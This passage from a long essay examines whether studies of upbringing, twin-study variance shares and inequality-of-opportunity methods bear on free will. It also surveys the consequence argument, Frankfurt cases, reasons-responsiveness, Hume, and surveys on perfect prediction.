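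Even if self-control has a strong effect, the Dunedin study is not clear evidence that deliberate self-improvement works. Three-year-olds do not choose how impulsive to be, so people who think unchosen factors determine how our lives go could count early self-control as one of them. Some of the Dunedin children did become more self-controlled as they grew up, and they did better at 32 than their early scores predicted. But nobody assigned that change at random, so it could reflect a better school or a calmer home as much as the children's own efforts.

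### Growth mindset

Trials of growth mindset come closer to testing whether people can change their lives by changing how they think. A growth mindset is the belief that people can develop their intelligence. Someone with this belief has more reason to keep working after a bad grade.

*A National Experiment Reveals Where a Growth Mindset Improves Achievement* (Yeager, Hanselman and colleagues, 2019) tested an online course of less than an hour with about 12,000 American students in their first year of high school. The course taught that demanding work strengthens the brain. It raised lower-achieving students' grades by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale, a small gain, but the course costs very little. The effect was larger in schools where other students also tended to take on hard problems, so the benefit to a student depended partly on her peers.

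Macnamara and Burgoyne (2023) are more sceptical. In *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students' Academic Achievement?*, they combined 63 studies with nearly 98,000 students and found an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations. The effect was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. In the six best-designed studies, the average was 0.02. Researchers with a financial interest in mindset training were more likely to report that it worked.

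Supporters reply that an average over all students hides benefits for those who are struggling, and another 2023 meta-analysis, by Burnette and colleagues, found larger effects in groups that should benefit under the theory. Both sides could be right, but neither has found that believing effort pays off is enough by itself to close much of the gap between rich and poor students.

### The success sequence

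Some American writers advise young people to follow the "success sequence" of finishing high school, getting a full-time job, and marrying before having children. *The Millennial Success Sequence* (Wang and Wilcox, 2017) found that 3% of Americans aged 28 to 34 who had followed all three steps were poor, compared with 53% of those who had followed none.

But people who follow the sequence differ from others before they start, and that alone could produce a large gap. Suppose that 100 people from comfortable families each have a 5% risk of being poor at 30, and 100 people from troubled families each have a 45% risk, whether or not they follow the sequence. If 80 of the first group and 20 of the second follow it, 13% of followers will be poor, compared with 37% of everyone else. The sequence would look very effective, even though following it changed nobody's risk.

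The real sequence surely makes some difference, because one of its steps is full-time work, and the American poverty line is low enough that a full-time wage usually lifts a small family above it. That step could account for much of the 3% figure, in which case the advice is largely a restatement of the fact that people with jobs are seldom poor. Following the advice also requires an available job, and a worker whose factory closes drops out of the sequence without choosing to.

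*Teenage Childbearing and Its Life Cycle Consequences* (Hotz, McElroy and Sanders, 2005) compared teenagers who had a baby with teenagers who became pregnant but miscarried. Miscarriage happens largely by chance, so the two groups should have been similar beforehand. By their late twenties, the mothers were earning no less than the women who had miscarried. Most of the usual gap between teenage mothers and other women therefore seems to come from differences that existed before pregnancy. This is one study of American women who were teenagers in the 1970s and early 1980s, and having a child early may do more harm now that more women go to college.

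Reeves, Rodrigue and Gold (2015) found in *Following the Success Sequence?* that Black Americans who had followed all three steps were less likely to reach a middle-class income than white Americans who had done the same.

### What follows for the argument

These studies support part of the argument from family background, because they show that childhood neighbourhood and the parents who raise a child both affect adult income. But background often works by changing what people have reason to do, and when those reasons changed in Michigan, people made different choices. The steps people take can also matter, as they did for the men who stayed in school until 15, though the same step may benefit a poor person less than a rich one.

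None of these studies measures free will directly, since researchers count an application the same way whether or not the student freely chose to apply.

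## Whether unexplained variation measures free choice

Researchers can't observe whether a choice was free, but some writers think they can measure freedom indirectly. They subtract the variation in life outcomes that genes and upbringing explain, and treat the rest as the room people have to choose for themselves. On that view, it is encouraging that parental income leaves about 88% of the variation in Americans' income ranks unexplained. The most developed version of the idea comes from studies of twins.

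### How twin studies divide up variation

Identical twins have virtually the same genes, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share about half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up in the same home, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes.

The standard model uses the same *h*² and *c*² as the adoption studies, for the shares of variation due to genes and to the shared home. The share left over, *e*², is called the non-shared environment. The model assumes that

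Correlation between identical twins = *h*² + *c*²

Correlation between fraternal twins = ½*h*² + *c*²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves ½*h*², which gives

*h*² = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)

*c*² = identical correlation − *h*²

*e*² = 1 − identical correlation

Suppose years of schooling correlate at 0.70 between identical twins and 0.45 between fraternal twins. Then *h*² is twice the difference, or 0.50, *c*² is 0.20 and *e*² is 0.30. Researchers can calculate *e*² without observing any of the experiences that made the twins differ, because it is 1 minus the correlation between identical twins raised together.

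The split depends on the assumption that identical twins don't have more similar environments than fraternal twins. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike, and this adds 0.05 to their correlation, the true *h*² in the example is 0.40 and the model's estimate is a quarter too high.

### Turkheimer's proposal

In 2000, Eric Turkheimer, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, summed up decades of behaviour genetics research in three "laws", which he restates in *Jayman on the Three Laws of Behavior Genetics*. The laws are that all behavioural traits are heritable, that growing up in the same family has less effect than genes, and that a substantial part of the variation comes from neither genes nor the shared family. By "heritable" he means only that people who are more alike genetically tend to be more alike in the trait. Even dog ownership is heritable in this sense,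 though there are no genes for owning a dog.

Other researchers had hoped to find the experiences that make twins and siblings differ. In 1987 Robert Plomin and a colleague raised the "gloomy prospect" that these experiences might mostly be accidents, illnesses and other chance events that scientists couldn't study systematically. Turkheimer and Mary Waldron reviewed the search in 2000 and found that the differences in experience that researchers had measured typically explained less than 3% of the variation. Turkheimer concluded that the gloomy prospect was true, but that it was bad news only for social scientists.

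Turkheimer turned this into a theory of free will in *Genetics and human agency* (2011), a four-page comment on another article. He wanted to defend the common-sense view that people are more responsible for a life of crime than for being short. Morris quotes him as writing, "The nonshared environment, in a phrase, is free will." He reasoned that if two people with the same genes and upbringing can still end up with different weights, then genes and upbringing do not fully determine a person's weight. He was not positing a soul outside the physical world. He listed *e*² for several traits and found the order plausible, with higher figures for weight than for height and for depression than for schizophrenia.

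Turkheimer (2019) wrote in *Genetics and Human Agency* that the gloomy prospect is, for individual people, "freedom; it is human agency". He was introducing work by the clinical psychologist Gena Gorlin, who questions the assumption that non-shared variation is random and suggests that it may come from people taking responsibility for the course of their lives. This is the most appealing form of the proposal, since identical twins surely differ partly because of their decisions. But *e*² would measure freedom only if it captured most of people's free decisions and not much else.

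### Harden's and Caplan's versions

Kathryn Paige Harden, a behavioural geneticist who studied under Turkheimer, took up his proposal in her 2021 book *The Genetic Lottery*. In a review article from the same year, she called *e*² "the free-will coefficient". She asked readers to imagine starting life again with the same genes and the same family. She inferred from twin research that you might earn more or avoid a divorce the second time, but that you probably wouldn't differ much in cognitive ability, education or mental illness.

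Harden was more cautious than Turkheimer. She described *e*² as an upper bound on how much agency people have, because random events in brain development also make twins differ. Turkheimer stressed how much genes and families leave undetermined, but Harden wrote that once we allow for genetic and environmental luck, "there is remarkably little territory left" for personal responsibility.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a related argument in a 2009 post on Econlib. He put the share of variation attributed to non-shared environment at typically about 50%, and reasoned that if free will affects behaviour, its effects would appear there. If genes and measured environments fully explained our choices, most people would count that as evidence for determinism. Caplan argued that they should therefore count the lack of a full explanation as evidence for free will.

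The logic is sound, but the evidence can be extremely weak. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that people have free will and that they don't. She gives today's data a 1% chance of fully explaining people's choices if there is no free will, and a 0.1% chance if there is. A full explanation would cut her confidence in free will from 50% to about 9%. Failure to find one would raise it only from 50% to 50.2%, because she thought failure almost equally likely either way. Peter Twieg, one of Caplan's readers, made the same point. He argued that determinists already expect human beings to be too complicated to predict from a short list of facts, so failed predictions count very little against determinism.

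Caplan's main reason for believing in free will is introspection, not evidence from twins. He regards free will as a claim about what people could do, regardless of what anyone can predict. For example, he wrote that we can be almost certain he won't shave his head tomorrow, but that he still could.

### What the remainder contains

Damien Morris, a researcher at King's College London, made the fullest critique in a series of three articles in 2025. He calls the proposal "free-will-by-subtraction" and argues that *e*² includes many things that nobody controls. If lightning strikes one identical twin and leaves him with a lifelong cognitive impairment, the resulting difference between him and his brother counts toward *e*². If *e*² were treated as free will, the injured twin would seem to be responsible for his own injury.

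Unexplained variation also includes the effects of good luck. Morris retells an example that Plomin and his colleague took from Charles Darwin. Darwin thought that the voyage of the *Beagle* had determined his whole career, and that it had depended on his uncle's offer to drive him thirty miles to Shrewsbury. If unexplained variation measured free choice, and Darwin had had an identical twin whom nobody offered a lift, the difference between their careers would have counted as a product of free will.

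Errors in the data also make twins look different. Suppose the trait is a test score, with the same correlations as in the schooling example, so that *e*² is again 0.30, and a tenth of the variation in scores is noise, such as lucky guesses. If everybody takes the test twice and researchers average the results, the noise falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the total variation from 1 to 0.95. *e*² then falls to 0.25 divided by 0.95, or about 0.26, even though taking a second test doesn't make anyone less free.

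Turkheimer accepts that measurement error must be subtracted from the unexplained variation, along with any measured differences in how parents treat siblings. But no survey can record every chance event, such as a lightning strike, so unrecorded accidents would still count as freedom.

Some results are also hard to believe. In Turkheimer's list, *e*² is 0.5 for sexual orientation and 0.4 for criminality, which implies that people have more control over whom they are attracted to than over whether they break the law. The 0.4 is actually for antisocial behaviour in general. Morris notes that the same study's figure for criminality alone was 0.25, which makes the gap wider.

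Turkheimer uses the number of arms people have to show that heritability can mislead. Genes give us two arms, but the heritability of arm number is zero because those genes hardly vary. Most of the variation comes from accidents, which usually happen to only one twin, so nearly all of it would fall into *e*², the unexplained share. If *e*² measured free choice, arm number would be among our freest choices.

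### Measuring more doesn't make anyone less free

In the schooling example, suppose researchers discover that differences between the twins' teachers explain a third of *e*². Subtracting this reduces the share left for free will from 0.30 to 0.20, even though the twins may have finished school decades ago and their decisions have not changed.

The unexplained share also depends on the method. Caplan's figures imply that genes and family together explain about half of the variation in a typical trait. Turkheimer writes in a blog post that the best predictions from measured DNA explain no more than 10 to 15%. If we count everything that specific measurements can't explain as freedom, as he suggested in 2000, the same people go from about half free to at least 85% free when researchers switch from comparing twins to measuring their DNA.

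Morris gives the example of identical triplets who were separated as babies and learned of one another at 19. After the discovery, an observer could have predicted a good deal about each of them from the other two. But their meeting did not make their earlier lives any more determined.

Turkheimer has accepted that something must cause the differences between siblings, and that scientists may one day understand those causes better. Morris argues that Turkheimer is therefore treating people as free wherever scientists are ignorant of the causes. If so, better research would make people less free, and anyone who values freedom should hope the research fails.

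### A share of the population's variation

Even a perfectly measured *e*² would describe how people in a population differ, not how any one of them came to act. Morris cites Swedish research in which genetic differences accounted for more than half of the variation in violent offending and differences between families for less than 15%, which leaves roughly a third for *e*². A judge couldn't conclude from this that a particular defendant was one-third free. The figure would be the same for a man who had planned a robbery for months and a man who had attacked a stranger during a psychotic episode.

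The share also changes when other people's circumstances change. In the schooling example, genes account for 50 of every 100 units of variation, families for 20 and everything else for 30. If a government made homes and schools so equal that family no longer affected how long children stay in education, the total would fall to 80 units and *e*² would rise from 30% to 37.5%. If *e*² measured free will, a girl whose home and school were already good would seem to have gained some because other children's homes and schools had improved.

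Real estimates have changed in this way. According to Morris, studies from several countries found that *e*² for education rose between the first and second halves of the twentieth century, while *e*² for height fell over the century. It is much harder to believe that people lost control over their height than that they gained more say over their schooling.

### Free choices in the explained part

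The remainder also leaves out many choices that look free. Suppose identical twins, Ana and Beth, both get the University of Michigan's letter promising free tuition, check the figures and apply because it is a good offer. Their matching decisions raise the correlation between identical twins, so the model attributes them to genes and upbringing, and the proposal does not count them as free. If Beth had instead lost the letter and missed the deadline, the difference between the sisters would have gone into *e*², and the proposal would have counted it as free choice.

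If every pair of identical twins weighed their options well and reached the same conclusions, *e*² would be zero. The forecasting studies also suggest that predictable outcomes can be chosen, since the best predictions of who would have a child relied on people's stated intentions. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who distinguish what causes an action from what controls it, would expect many free choices to be predictable from a person's character and situation.

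A defender of the proposal could reply that some choices contribute to the explained variation and others to the unexplained, and that *e*² at least captures the ones that depart from a person's starting point. It may capture some of those, but it also leaves out Ana's and Beth's decisions and includes accidents such as lightning strikes, both in unknown amounts. *e*² is therefore neither a lower bound on freedom nor the upper bound Harden thought it was.

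### How the argument has developed

Turkheimer describes himself as a compatibilist. Morris argues that he is really a libertarian, because if causes take away freedom and people are still free, some behaviour must be uncaused. This conclusion may not follow, because a compatibilist could consistently hold that a person's own decisions are both caused and free, and that twin differences are just a convenient place to look for them. But that view would give Turkheimer no reason to exclude decisions that identical twins have in common, so *e*² would still be the wrong measure of free choice.

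Morris develops his own, compatibilist answer in the third article. He holds that people are responsible for what they do when they can respond to ordinary incentives such as praise and punishment, and that a cause reduces responsibility only if it severely damages this capacity. Readers can accept his criticism of *e*² without accepting that answer. A free will sceptic would agree with him that we have no more control over luck in the non-shared environment than over luck in genes or parents.

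The journal that published the series invited Turkheimer and Harden to reply, but both declined. Peter Visscher, a quantitative geneticist, provided a commentary instead, *In Defence of Behavioral Genetics* (2026). He found Morris's arguments cogent. The idea that a correlation between twins could measure free will was new to him, and he thought it rather far-fetched. His support doesn't add much on the philosophical question, because he says he is no philosopher and had not read the Turkheimer papers that Morris criticises. He also discloses that Turkheimer had once accused him of using eugenic language. His article mainly defends behavioural genetics as a science.

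In *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability*, an interview about his 2024 book, Turkheimer told the psychiatrist Awais Aftab that the failure to trace behaviour to particular genes or experiences is "a bulwark against determinism". He doubts that people would want to live in a world where scientists could predict how their lives would go. But he also called it an illusion that the shares of variation in a twin model correspond to causal processes. If he is right, *e*² doesn't correspond to a process of free choice either. His later view of the statistics therefore seems to undermine his earlier use of them.

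Harden's 2026 book *Original Sin* is about blame, and the interviews and reviews suggest that she no longer tries to put a number on freedom. In Nautilus' *The Bad Seed and the Problem of Blame*, she says she is suspicious of very definitive answers to a question as old as free will. She adds that we will go on experiencing ourselves as choosing, whatever the truth is. Undark's *How Genetics Shapes Our Ideas About Vice and Blame* (2026) quotes her as calling people "moral agents embedded in an animal biology". She wants to keep punishment but combine it with forgiveness, which is a very different aim from calculating how much responsibility remains after subtracting genes and family.

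Harden also describes evidence that most people don't reason by subtraction. In Literary Hub's *Kathryn Paige Harden on Behavior, Genetics, and Blame*, she says that aggression is as heritable as body weight, but that people respond to the two facts in opposite ways. Those who think body weight is biological tend to blame people less for it. But when psychologists asked how likely the child of a sperm donor who committed murder would be to commit a violent crime, those who thought violence could be inherited wanted harsher punishment. Harden suggests that they may see such offenders as more dangerous or less likely to change. People may be judging badly, but this evidence makes subtraction hard to defend as common sense.

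### Circumstances and effort in economics

Economists who study inequality of opportunity similarly split inequality into a part due to circumstances, such as sex, place of birth and parents' education, and a remainder that they often call effort. The economist John Roemer set out the most influential version in his 1998 book *Equality of Opportunity*.

Roemer saw that effort itself depends on circumstances. A student who shares a bedroom and works evenings in a shop will find it harder to do homework than one with a quiet study. Roemer therefore sorted people into groups with the same circumstances, which he called types, and compared their effort by rank within their type.

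| Rank within type | Weekly homework, parents without degrees | Weekly homework, parents with degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Second | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| Middle | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Fourth | 8 hours | 15 hours |
| Highest | 10 hours | 18 hours |

Roemer measures a student's effort by her rank among students from similar backgrounds, a group he calls a type. A student whose parents have no degree and who does 8 hours of homework ranks fourth from the bottom of her type, while a graduate's daughter who does 9 hours ranks second from the bottom of hers. Roemer counts the first student as having made more effort, although she did an hour less, because no student chose how much homework is normal for people in her situation. In his view, opportunities are equal when people at the same rank in different types get equally good results.

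One objection is that, under this rule, members of a type are never held responsible for the type's low average, even if every one of them could easily have done more. Roemer would reply that a low average is itself a sign that something about the type makes the work harder. That is plausible in the case of homework and shared bedrooms, but the ranking depends on this assumption and can't prove it.

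Researchers seldom have good data on effort, so most work from incomes. They replace each person's income with the average for their type, measure how much inequality is left, and divide that by total inequality. Suppose one type has three people earning $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000, and another has three earning $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000. The type averages are $30,000 and $60,000. If we measure inequality by the variance, differences between the types account for 57% of it. The method counts the rest as effort, including any part due to luck, illness or errors in the data. *e*² has the same problem.

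The estimates vary widely, from under a fifth in Denmark to over three-quarters in South Africa in the 72-country study by Ferreira and colleagues. They are usually lower bounds, because no survey records every circumstance. When researchers add another circumstance, they split the types more finely, and the differences between types can grow but can't shrink. In the example, suppose the top earner in each type had a healthy mother and the other two had sick mothers. Splitting each type by the mother's health raises the share due to circumstances from 57% to 89%.

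The example also shows how the estimate can be too high. With only six people, the mother's health could match their incomes by coincidence. If we kept splitting until each person had their own type, circumstances would account for 100% of the inequality, and we would have learned nothing. Researchers with small samples and many types therefore risk overstating the share.

The unexplained share also depends on a moral decision about what counts as a circumstance. In 2017 Roemer and three colleagues argued that children aren't responsible for their choices before an age of consent, so their behavior and performance at school should count as circumstances too. This change raised the share attributed to circumstances from 27% to 43% in their American data and from 18% to 27% in their British data. If the remainder measured freedom, this reclassification alone would have reduced the Americans'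 freedom by more than a fifth. Roemer doesn't claim to measure freedom in that sense, and he leaves it to each society to decide what its members are responsible for.

In his 1989 essay *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that egalitarians should try to remove disadvantages that don't reflect people's genuine choices. He knew critics would say that this makes politics depend on an unsolved problem in metaphysics. He admitted that "we may indeed be up to our necks in the free will problem", but didn't think this was a reason to give up the argument. He also thought that choices can be more or less genuine, so we don't always need a yes-or-no answer about whether a choice was genuine.

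Roemer's method runs into the same problem whenever someone proposes a new circumstance. Suppose a student ranks last in her type for homework, and a doctor then finds that she has dyslexia. Most of us would add dyslexia to the list of circumstances and stop blaming her for part of the gap. If she is bored by schoolwork instead, we may hesitate, although she didn't choose to find it boring. A free will sceptic would keep adding causes until nothing remained under effort, while a compatibilist would stop where the student could have worked harder if she had seen good reason to. Researchers can't use the data to decide between them, because they have to choose what counts as a circumstance before they can calculate the share.

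## Compatibilism and the freedom of predictable choices

A student who skips her homework because it bores her did not choose to find it boring. Whether skipping it can still be up to her depends on step 4 of the argument from family background, the claim that no one freely chooses what unchosen factors fix. Compatibilists reject that claim. The best-known argument for it is the consequence argument.

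### The consequence argument

Peter van Inwagen (1983), in *Three Arguments for Incompatibilism*, argued that if determinism is true, everything we do follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world in the remote past. He reasoned that because we have no power over the laws or the past, we would then have no power over what follows from them, including our present actions.

One of his three versions spells this out in symbols. N*p* means that *p* is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is true. Van Inwagen relies on two rules, which we can call the necessity rule and the transfer rule:

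- Necessity: if *p* is necessarily true, then N*p*. No one has any choice about whether 7 is a prime number.
- Transfer: if N*p* and N(if *p*, then *q*), then N*q*. No one had any choice about whether Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, or about whether such an eruption would destroy Pompeii, so no one had any choice about whether it destroyed Pompeii.

Suppose determinism is true and Dana, the seventeen-year-old deciding whether to apply to college, lets the deadline pass. Let P be the complete state of the world at some moment before anyone was born, L the laws of nature, and A the fact that Dana does not apply.

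1. Necessarily, if P and L, then A. (This follows from determinism.)
2. Necessarily, if P, then (if L, then A). (This is line 1 in another form.)
3. N(if P, then (if L, then A)). (From line 2, by the necessity rule.)
4. NP. (No one has any choice about the remote past.)
5. N(if L, then A). (From lines 3 and 4, by the transfer rule.)
6. NL. (No one has any choice about the laws of nature.)
7. NA. (From lines 5 and 6, by the transfer rule.)

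So no one, including Dana, has any choice about whether she applies.

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a flaw in the rules. Together, the rules imply that if no one has a choice about *p* and no one has a choice about *q*, then no one has a choice about whether both are true. Suppose nobody tosses a coin, although somebody could have. No one had a choice about the fact that it didn't land heads, because a toss would only have given it a chance of doing so. The same is true of tails. But somebody did have a choice about whether it landed neither way, because she could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and redefined N to avoid it, so the flaw did not end the debate.

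### What income statistics would have to supply

Line 1 is about the complete past and all the laws of nature. If we replace P with "Dana's parents are at the 20th income percentile", line 1 is false, because about 39% of the children of such parents enrol in college. Adding the thousands of facts in a childhood survey doesn't make it true, since those facts leave most of the differences between teenagers unexplained.

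A weaker version of the argument uses odds. Dana has no choice about her parents' income, or about the fact that 61% of the children of such parents don't enrol. It follows at most that she has no choice about belonging to a group in which 61% don't enrol, which leaves open whether she has a choice about enrolling herself.

Better forecasts wouldn't establish determinism either, because an outcome can be predictable without being determined. Like Sapolsky's argument, the consequence argument doesn't depend on income statistics, so it is equally strong whether a country's rank slope is steep or flat. Van Inwagen himself believes that people have free will and concludes that determinism is false, and correlations in tax records give him no reason to change his mind.

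### Whether Dana could have applied

The consequence argument is still a problem for anyone who thinks free will can exist in a deterministic world. One traditional answer depends on what "Dana could have applied" means. G. E. Moore suggested in *Ethics* (1912) that "she could have" often means "she would have, if she had chosen to". This can be true even if determinism is true. Dana had the form, a computer and enough time, so she would have applied if she had chosen to.

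On this reading, the transfer rule fails. Dana has no choice about the remote past or the laws of nature, because she would not have succeeded if she had tried to change them. She does have a choice about whether to apply, because she would have succeeded if she had tried, even though P and L guarantee that she won't try. Van Inwagen replied that the transfer rule is more obviously right than Moore's account of "could".

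Moore's account also fails for people who are unable to choose. In 1968 Keith Lehrer described a man with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of blood. If the man chose to take one, he would take it. But he can't bring himself to choose to, so it seems false that he could have taken one. Luke, whose fear of open spaces stops him from choosing to go outside, is in the same position. It doesn't help to add that the man would have chosen to take a sweet if he had wanted to, because he may be just as unable to want one.

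Some recent compatibilists, such as Kadri Vihvelin, treat the ability to choose like other abilities and dispositions. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, because it would break if it were dropped without the foam, and a sleeping pianist still has the ability to play the piano. In this sense, Dana can choose to apply if she has the kind of mind that leads people to weigh such options and sometimes take them. The man with the aversion lacks the ability to choose a sweet, because his phobia would override almost any reason to take one.

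An incompatibilist can accept all this and object that a general ability isn't enough. The pianist has the skill, but she can't play while she is asleep. If determinism is true, Dana has the general ability to choose to apply, but everything about that evening rules out her using it. Compatibilists answer that we never ask for more than this in ordinary life. When a teacher tells a student that he could have checked his work, she means that he knew how to and that nothing was stopping him, not that he might have checked it with every atom in the universe in the same place. The two sides disagree about whether that is enough, and examples like these rarely change anyone's mind.

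Compatibilists who keep the transfer rule have to deny line 4 or line 6. *No Easy Compatibilism* points out that denying the fixity of the past or of the laws has theoretical drawbacks, and argues that several newer strategies don't avoid the problem easily. In 1981, David Lewis explained what denying the fixity of the laws involves. In a deterministic world, if Dana had applied, either the whole past or some law would have been at least slightly different. Lewis thought some law would have been different, but he denied that this gives Dana the power to break laws of nature, for example by throwing a stone faster than light. On his view, she is only able to do something ordinary, such as filling in a form, that she would never have done if the laws had been exactly as they are. Many incompatibilists doubt that anyone has even that ability.

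### Frankfurt's cases

Harry Frankfurt took a different approach in 1969, arguing that people can be morally responsible for an act even if they could not have done anything else. Determinism would then not rule out responsibility merely by removing every alternative. In a typical version of his example, a man called Black wants Jones to steal a car. Black has secretly put a device in Jones's brain that lets him make Jones decide to steal it, but he would rather not use the device, so he waits to see what Jones will do. Jones thinks it over and decides to steal the car for his own reasons, and Black never uses the device.

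Jones could not have avoided stealing the car, because Black would have stepped in. But Black played no part in what happened, and Jones seems just as much to blame as if Black had stayed at home. If so, blame doesn't require the ability to do otherwise.

Robert Kane and David Widerker developed the main objection, which concerns how Black knows when to step in. Perhaps Jones blushes whenever he is about to decide to steal. If the blush and its causes guarantee the decision, then something earlier determined Jones's choice, and an incompatibilist will not agree that he is to blame. If the blush only makes the decision likely, Jones could have blushed and then decided not to steal, so he had an alternative. Frankfurt's defenders have designed cases to avoid this dilemma. In one, a process in Jones's brain will produce the decision at a set time unless he has already reached it on his own.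 Philosophers still disagree about whether such cases succeed.

Even a successful case would show only that Jones doesn't need alternatives to be morally responsible. He might still need to be the source of his decision in a way that determinism rules out. Some incompatibilists accept Frankfurt's conclusion and base their view entirely on that requirement.

Frankfurt's point does help against the common inference that people with few real chances didn't make their own decisions. Suppose Dana decides not to apply to college because she wants to work in her uncle's garage. Unknown to her, the college has lost her school's transcripts and would have rejected her anyway. She couldn't have gotten in, but her decision not to apply could still be her own. We therefore can't infer how poor students made up their minds from evidence that they had few real chances.

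### A student who would apply if the college waived the fee

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person is responsible for an act when it comes from a decision process that is her own and is responsive to reasons. To be responsive, the process must allow her to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand. It must also be capable of reacting to them, so that in at least some situations where she had a good reason to act differently, she would do so for that reason.

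They ask about the process instead of the whole person because of Frankfurt's cases. With Black standing by, Jones would steal the car whatever reasons he had. But the thinking that actually led him to steal it would have led him not to if he had spotted a police officer.

Dana can pay the $75 application fee, but it would take a week's wages from her weekend job, and she decides that a doubtful chance of admission isn't worth that much. She would apply if the college waived the fee, and she would drop the idea sooner if it were $300. She also sees why a friend with better grades finds the fee worth paying. Fischer and Ravizza would say that she controls her decision, even if a neighbour who knew about the fee and her wages could have predicted it with certainty. The neighbour's prediction would be reliable because Dana responds to the same facts that he used. The trial in which a tuition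 offer more than doubled applications to the University of Michigan suggests that many students respond to cost as she does.

A classmate of hers panics at the sight of official forms. He would not apply even if the college waived the fee or promised free tuition, or if a counsellor sat beside him. Neither student applies, so a survey would record them identically, but his panic would stop him whatever reasons he had to apply.

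Dana controls her decision, but that doesn't mean she deserves blame for it. A free choice can be sensible, and giving up a week's wages for a small chance of admission may be a bad bet. If she had no way of raising $75, her responsiveness would hardly matter, because she wouldn't have the option.

Alfred Mele found a case in which Fischer and Ravizza seem to require too little for responsibility. A man with severe agoraphobia has not left his house for ten years and would not leave it even for his daughter's wedding next door, but he would run outside if the house caught fire. So he would react to at least one good reason, and their theory requires him to react to only one. Fischer and Ravizza had argued that anyone who can react to one reason can react to any, but it is hard to believe that this man could leave for the wedding. A natural repair is to require people to react to a reasonable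 range of ordinary reasons. Dana passes this test easily, because a $75 fee is an ordinary reason. The repair makes responsibility a matter of degree, and somebody has to decide how wide the range must be.

Incompatibilists object, more basically, that what Dana would do if the fee were lower concerns a situation she wasn't in. If determinism is true, then with the fee at $75 and the past as it was, she had to decide against applying. Fischer and Ravizza accept this, but they use Frankfurt's cases to argue that she is responsible even if she could not have decided otherwise. Readers who think those cases fail will not find responsiveness enough for responsibility. Others worry that someone could implant a responsive process in a person through manipulation, which is a central argument for free will scepticism.

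### Being predictable to people who know us

Hume thought that the conflict between freedom and regular causes was largely a confusion over words. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he pointed out that we rely on people's motives as confidently as on physical objects. A prisoner on his way to the scaffold expects his guards to stay loyal as firmly as he expects the axe to cut. A man who leaves a purse full of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon may as well expect it to fly away like a feather as to find it there an hour later. And Hume is sure that an honest and wealthy friend who visits him at home will not stab him to steal his silver inkstand.

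In Hume's view, none of this makes the friend unfree. He defined liberty as a power to act or not to act according to what we will, and held that everyone has it who is not "a prisoner and in chains". The friend would stab Hume if he chose to, but he doesn't choose to. Hume added that blame would make no sense without a steady link between character and action. If a cruel act came from nothing lasting in a person, we would learn nothing about her from it and would have no reason to blame her for it the next day.

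Hume's definition is close to Moore's, so the case of the red sweets counts against it too, but his observation about prediction doesn't depend on the definition. Mill made the same observation a century later, writing that we feel no less free when people who know us well are sure how we will act. We often take their doubt as a sign that they don't understand our character, and we sometimes resent it. For example, a woman married for thirty years might resent her husband for being unsure whether she would read his private letters.

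Dana might still resent a prediction of her decision based on her parents' tax return. Her objection would be reasonable, and Hume's examples don't cover it. Her mother predicts what she will do from what Dana cares about, while the tax office would predict it without knowing what she cares about and make the same prediction for every child at the 20th percentile. Such a prediction can be insulting and will often be wrong, but it doesn't follow that the tax office has found something that prevents Dana from making the decision herself.

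### What ordinary people think about perfect prediction

Experimental philosophers, who use surveys to study how people apply philosophical concepts, have tested whether most people share Hume's attitude. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter gave people stories about future brain scanners that predict every decision perfectly from earlier brain activity (*It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, 2014). Most still judged that the person in the story had free will and was responsible, unless the scanner also allowed scientists to manipulate her decisions. The results were similar when the stories stressed that the mind is purely physical, and when mind-readers replaced the scanners.

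Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, report responses to a scenario of this kind, in which a woman called Jill wears a scanning cap for a month. Neuroscientists predict everything she decides before she is aware of it, even when she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second. Of 122 students at Georgia State University, 91% agreed that Jill voted for governor of her own free will, and only 12% agreed that people would not have free will if the technology existed. In another version, the scientists could also change her decisions without her knowledge. When they changed a decision, 80% said that she lacked free will. When they had that power but left a decision alone, as Black does with Jones, 74% still said that she had decided freely and 83% held her responsible.

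Nahmias and Thompson think that people deny free will when they believe a person's reasons have been bypassed, meaning that she would have done the same thing whatever she wanted or believed. Most of their students didn't read the prediction story that way, and only 21% agreed that Jill's reasons had no effect on what she did.

Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, doubted that people had really accepted the story. They repeated the 2014 experiment with 102 American adults, and 94% of those who read the prediction version said Jill chose freely. But 69% of that group also said she could have voted for someone else after the predictive brain activity occurred, and 84% said she could have changed her mind once she became aware of her decision. Rose and colleagues concluded that people who seem untroubled by perfect prediction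 tacitly assume it could fail.

The phrase "could have voted for someone else" has the same ambiguity that was at issue in the debate over Moore. Some participants may have meant only that Jill would have voted differently if she had wanted to. Rose and colleagues tried to rule out this reading in a later experiment about pressing a button with the left or right hand. They asked people to imagine the universe recreated exactly as it was just before Jill decided, and to estimate the chance that she would use the other hand. In the prediction version, 69% gave a figure other than 0% or 100%, which suggests that they thought the outcome was open. But 48% of those who read that scientists had controlled Jill's hand through her brain also gave such a figure, so the question may have measured confusion as well as beliefs about free choice.

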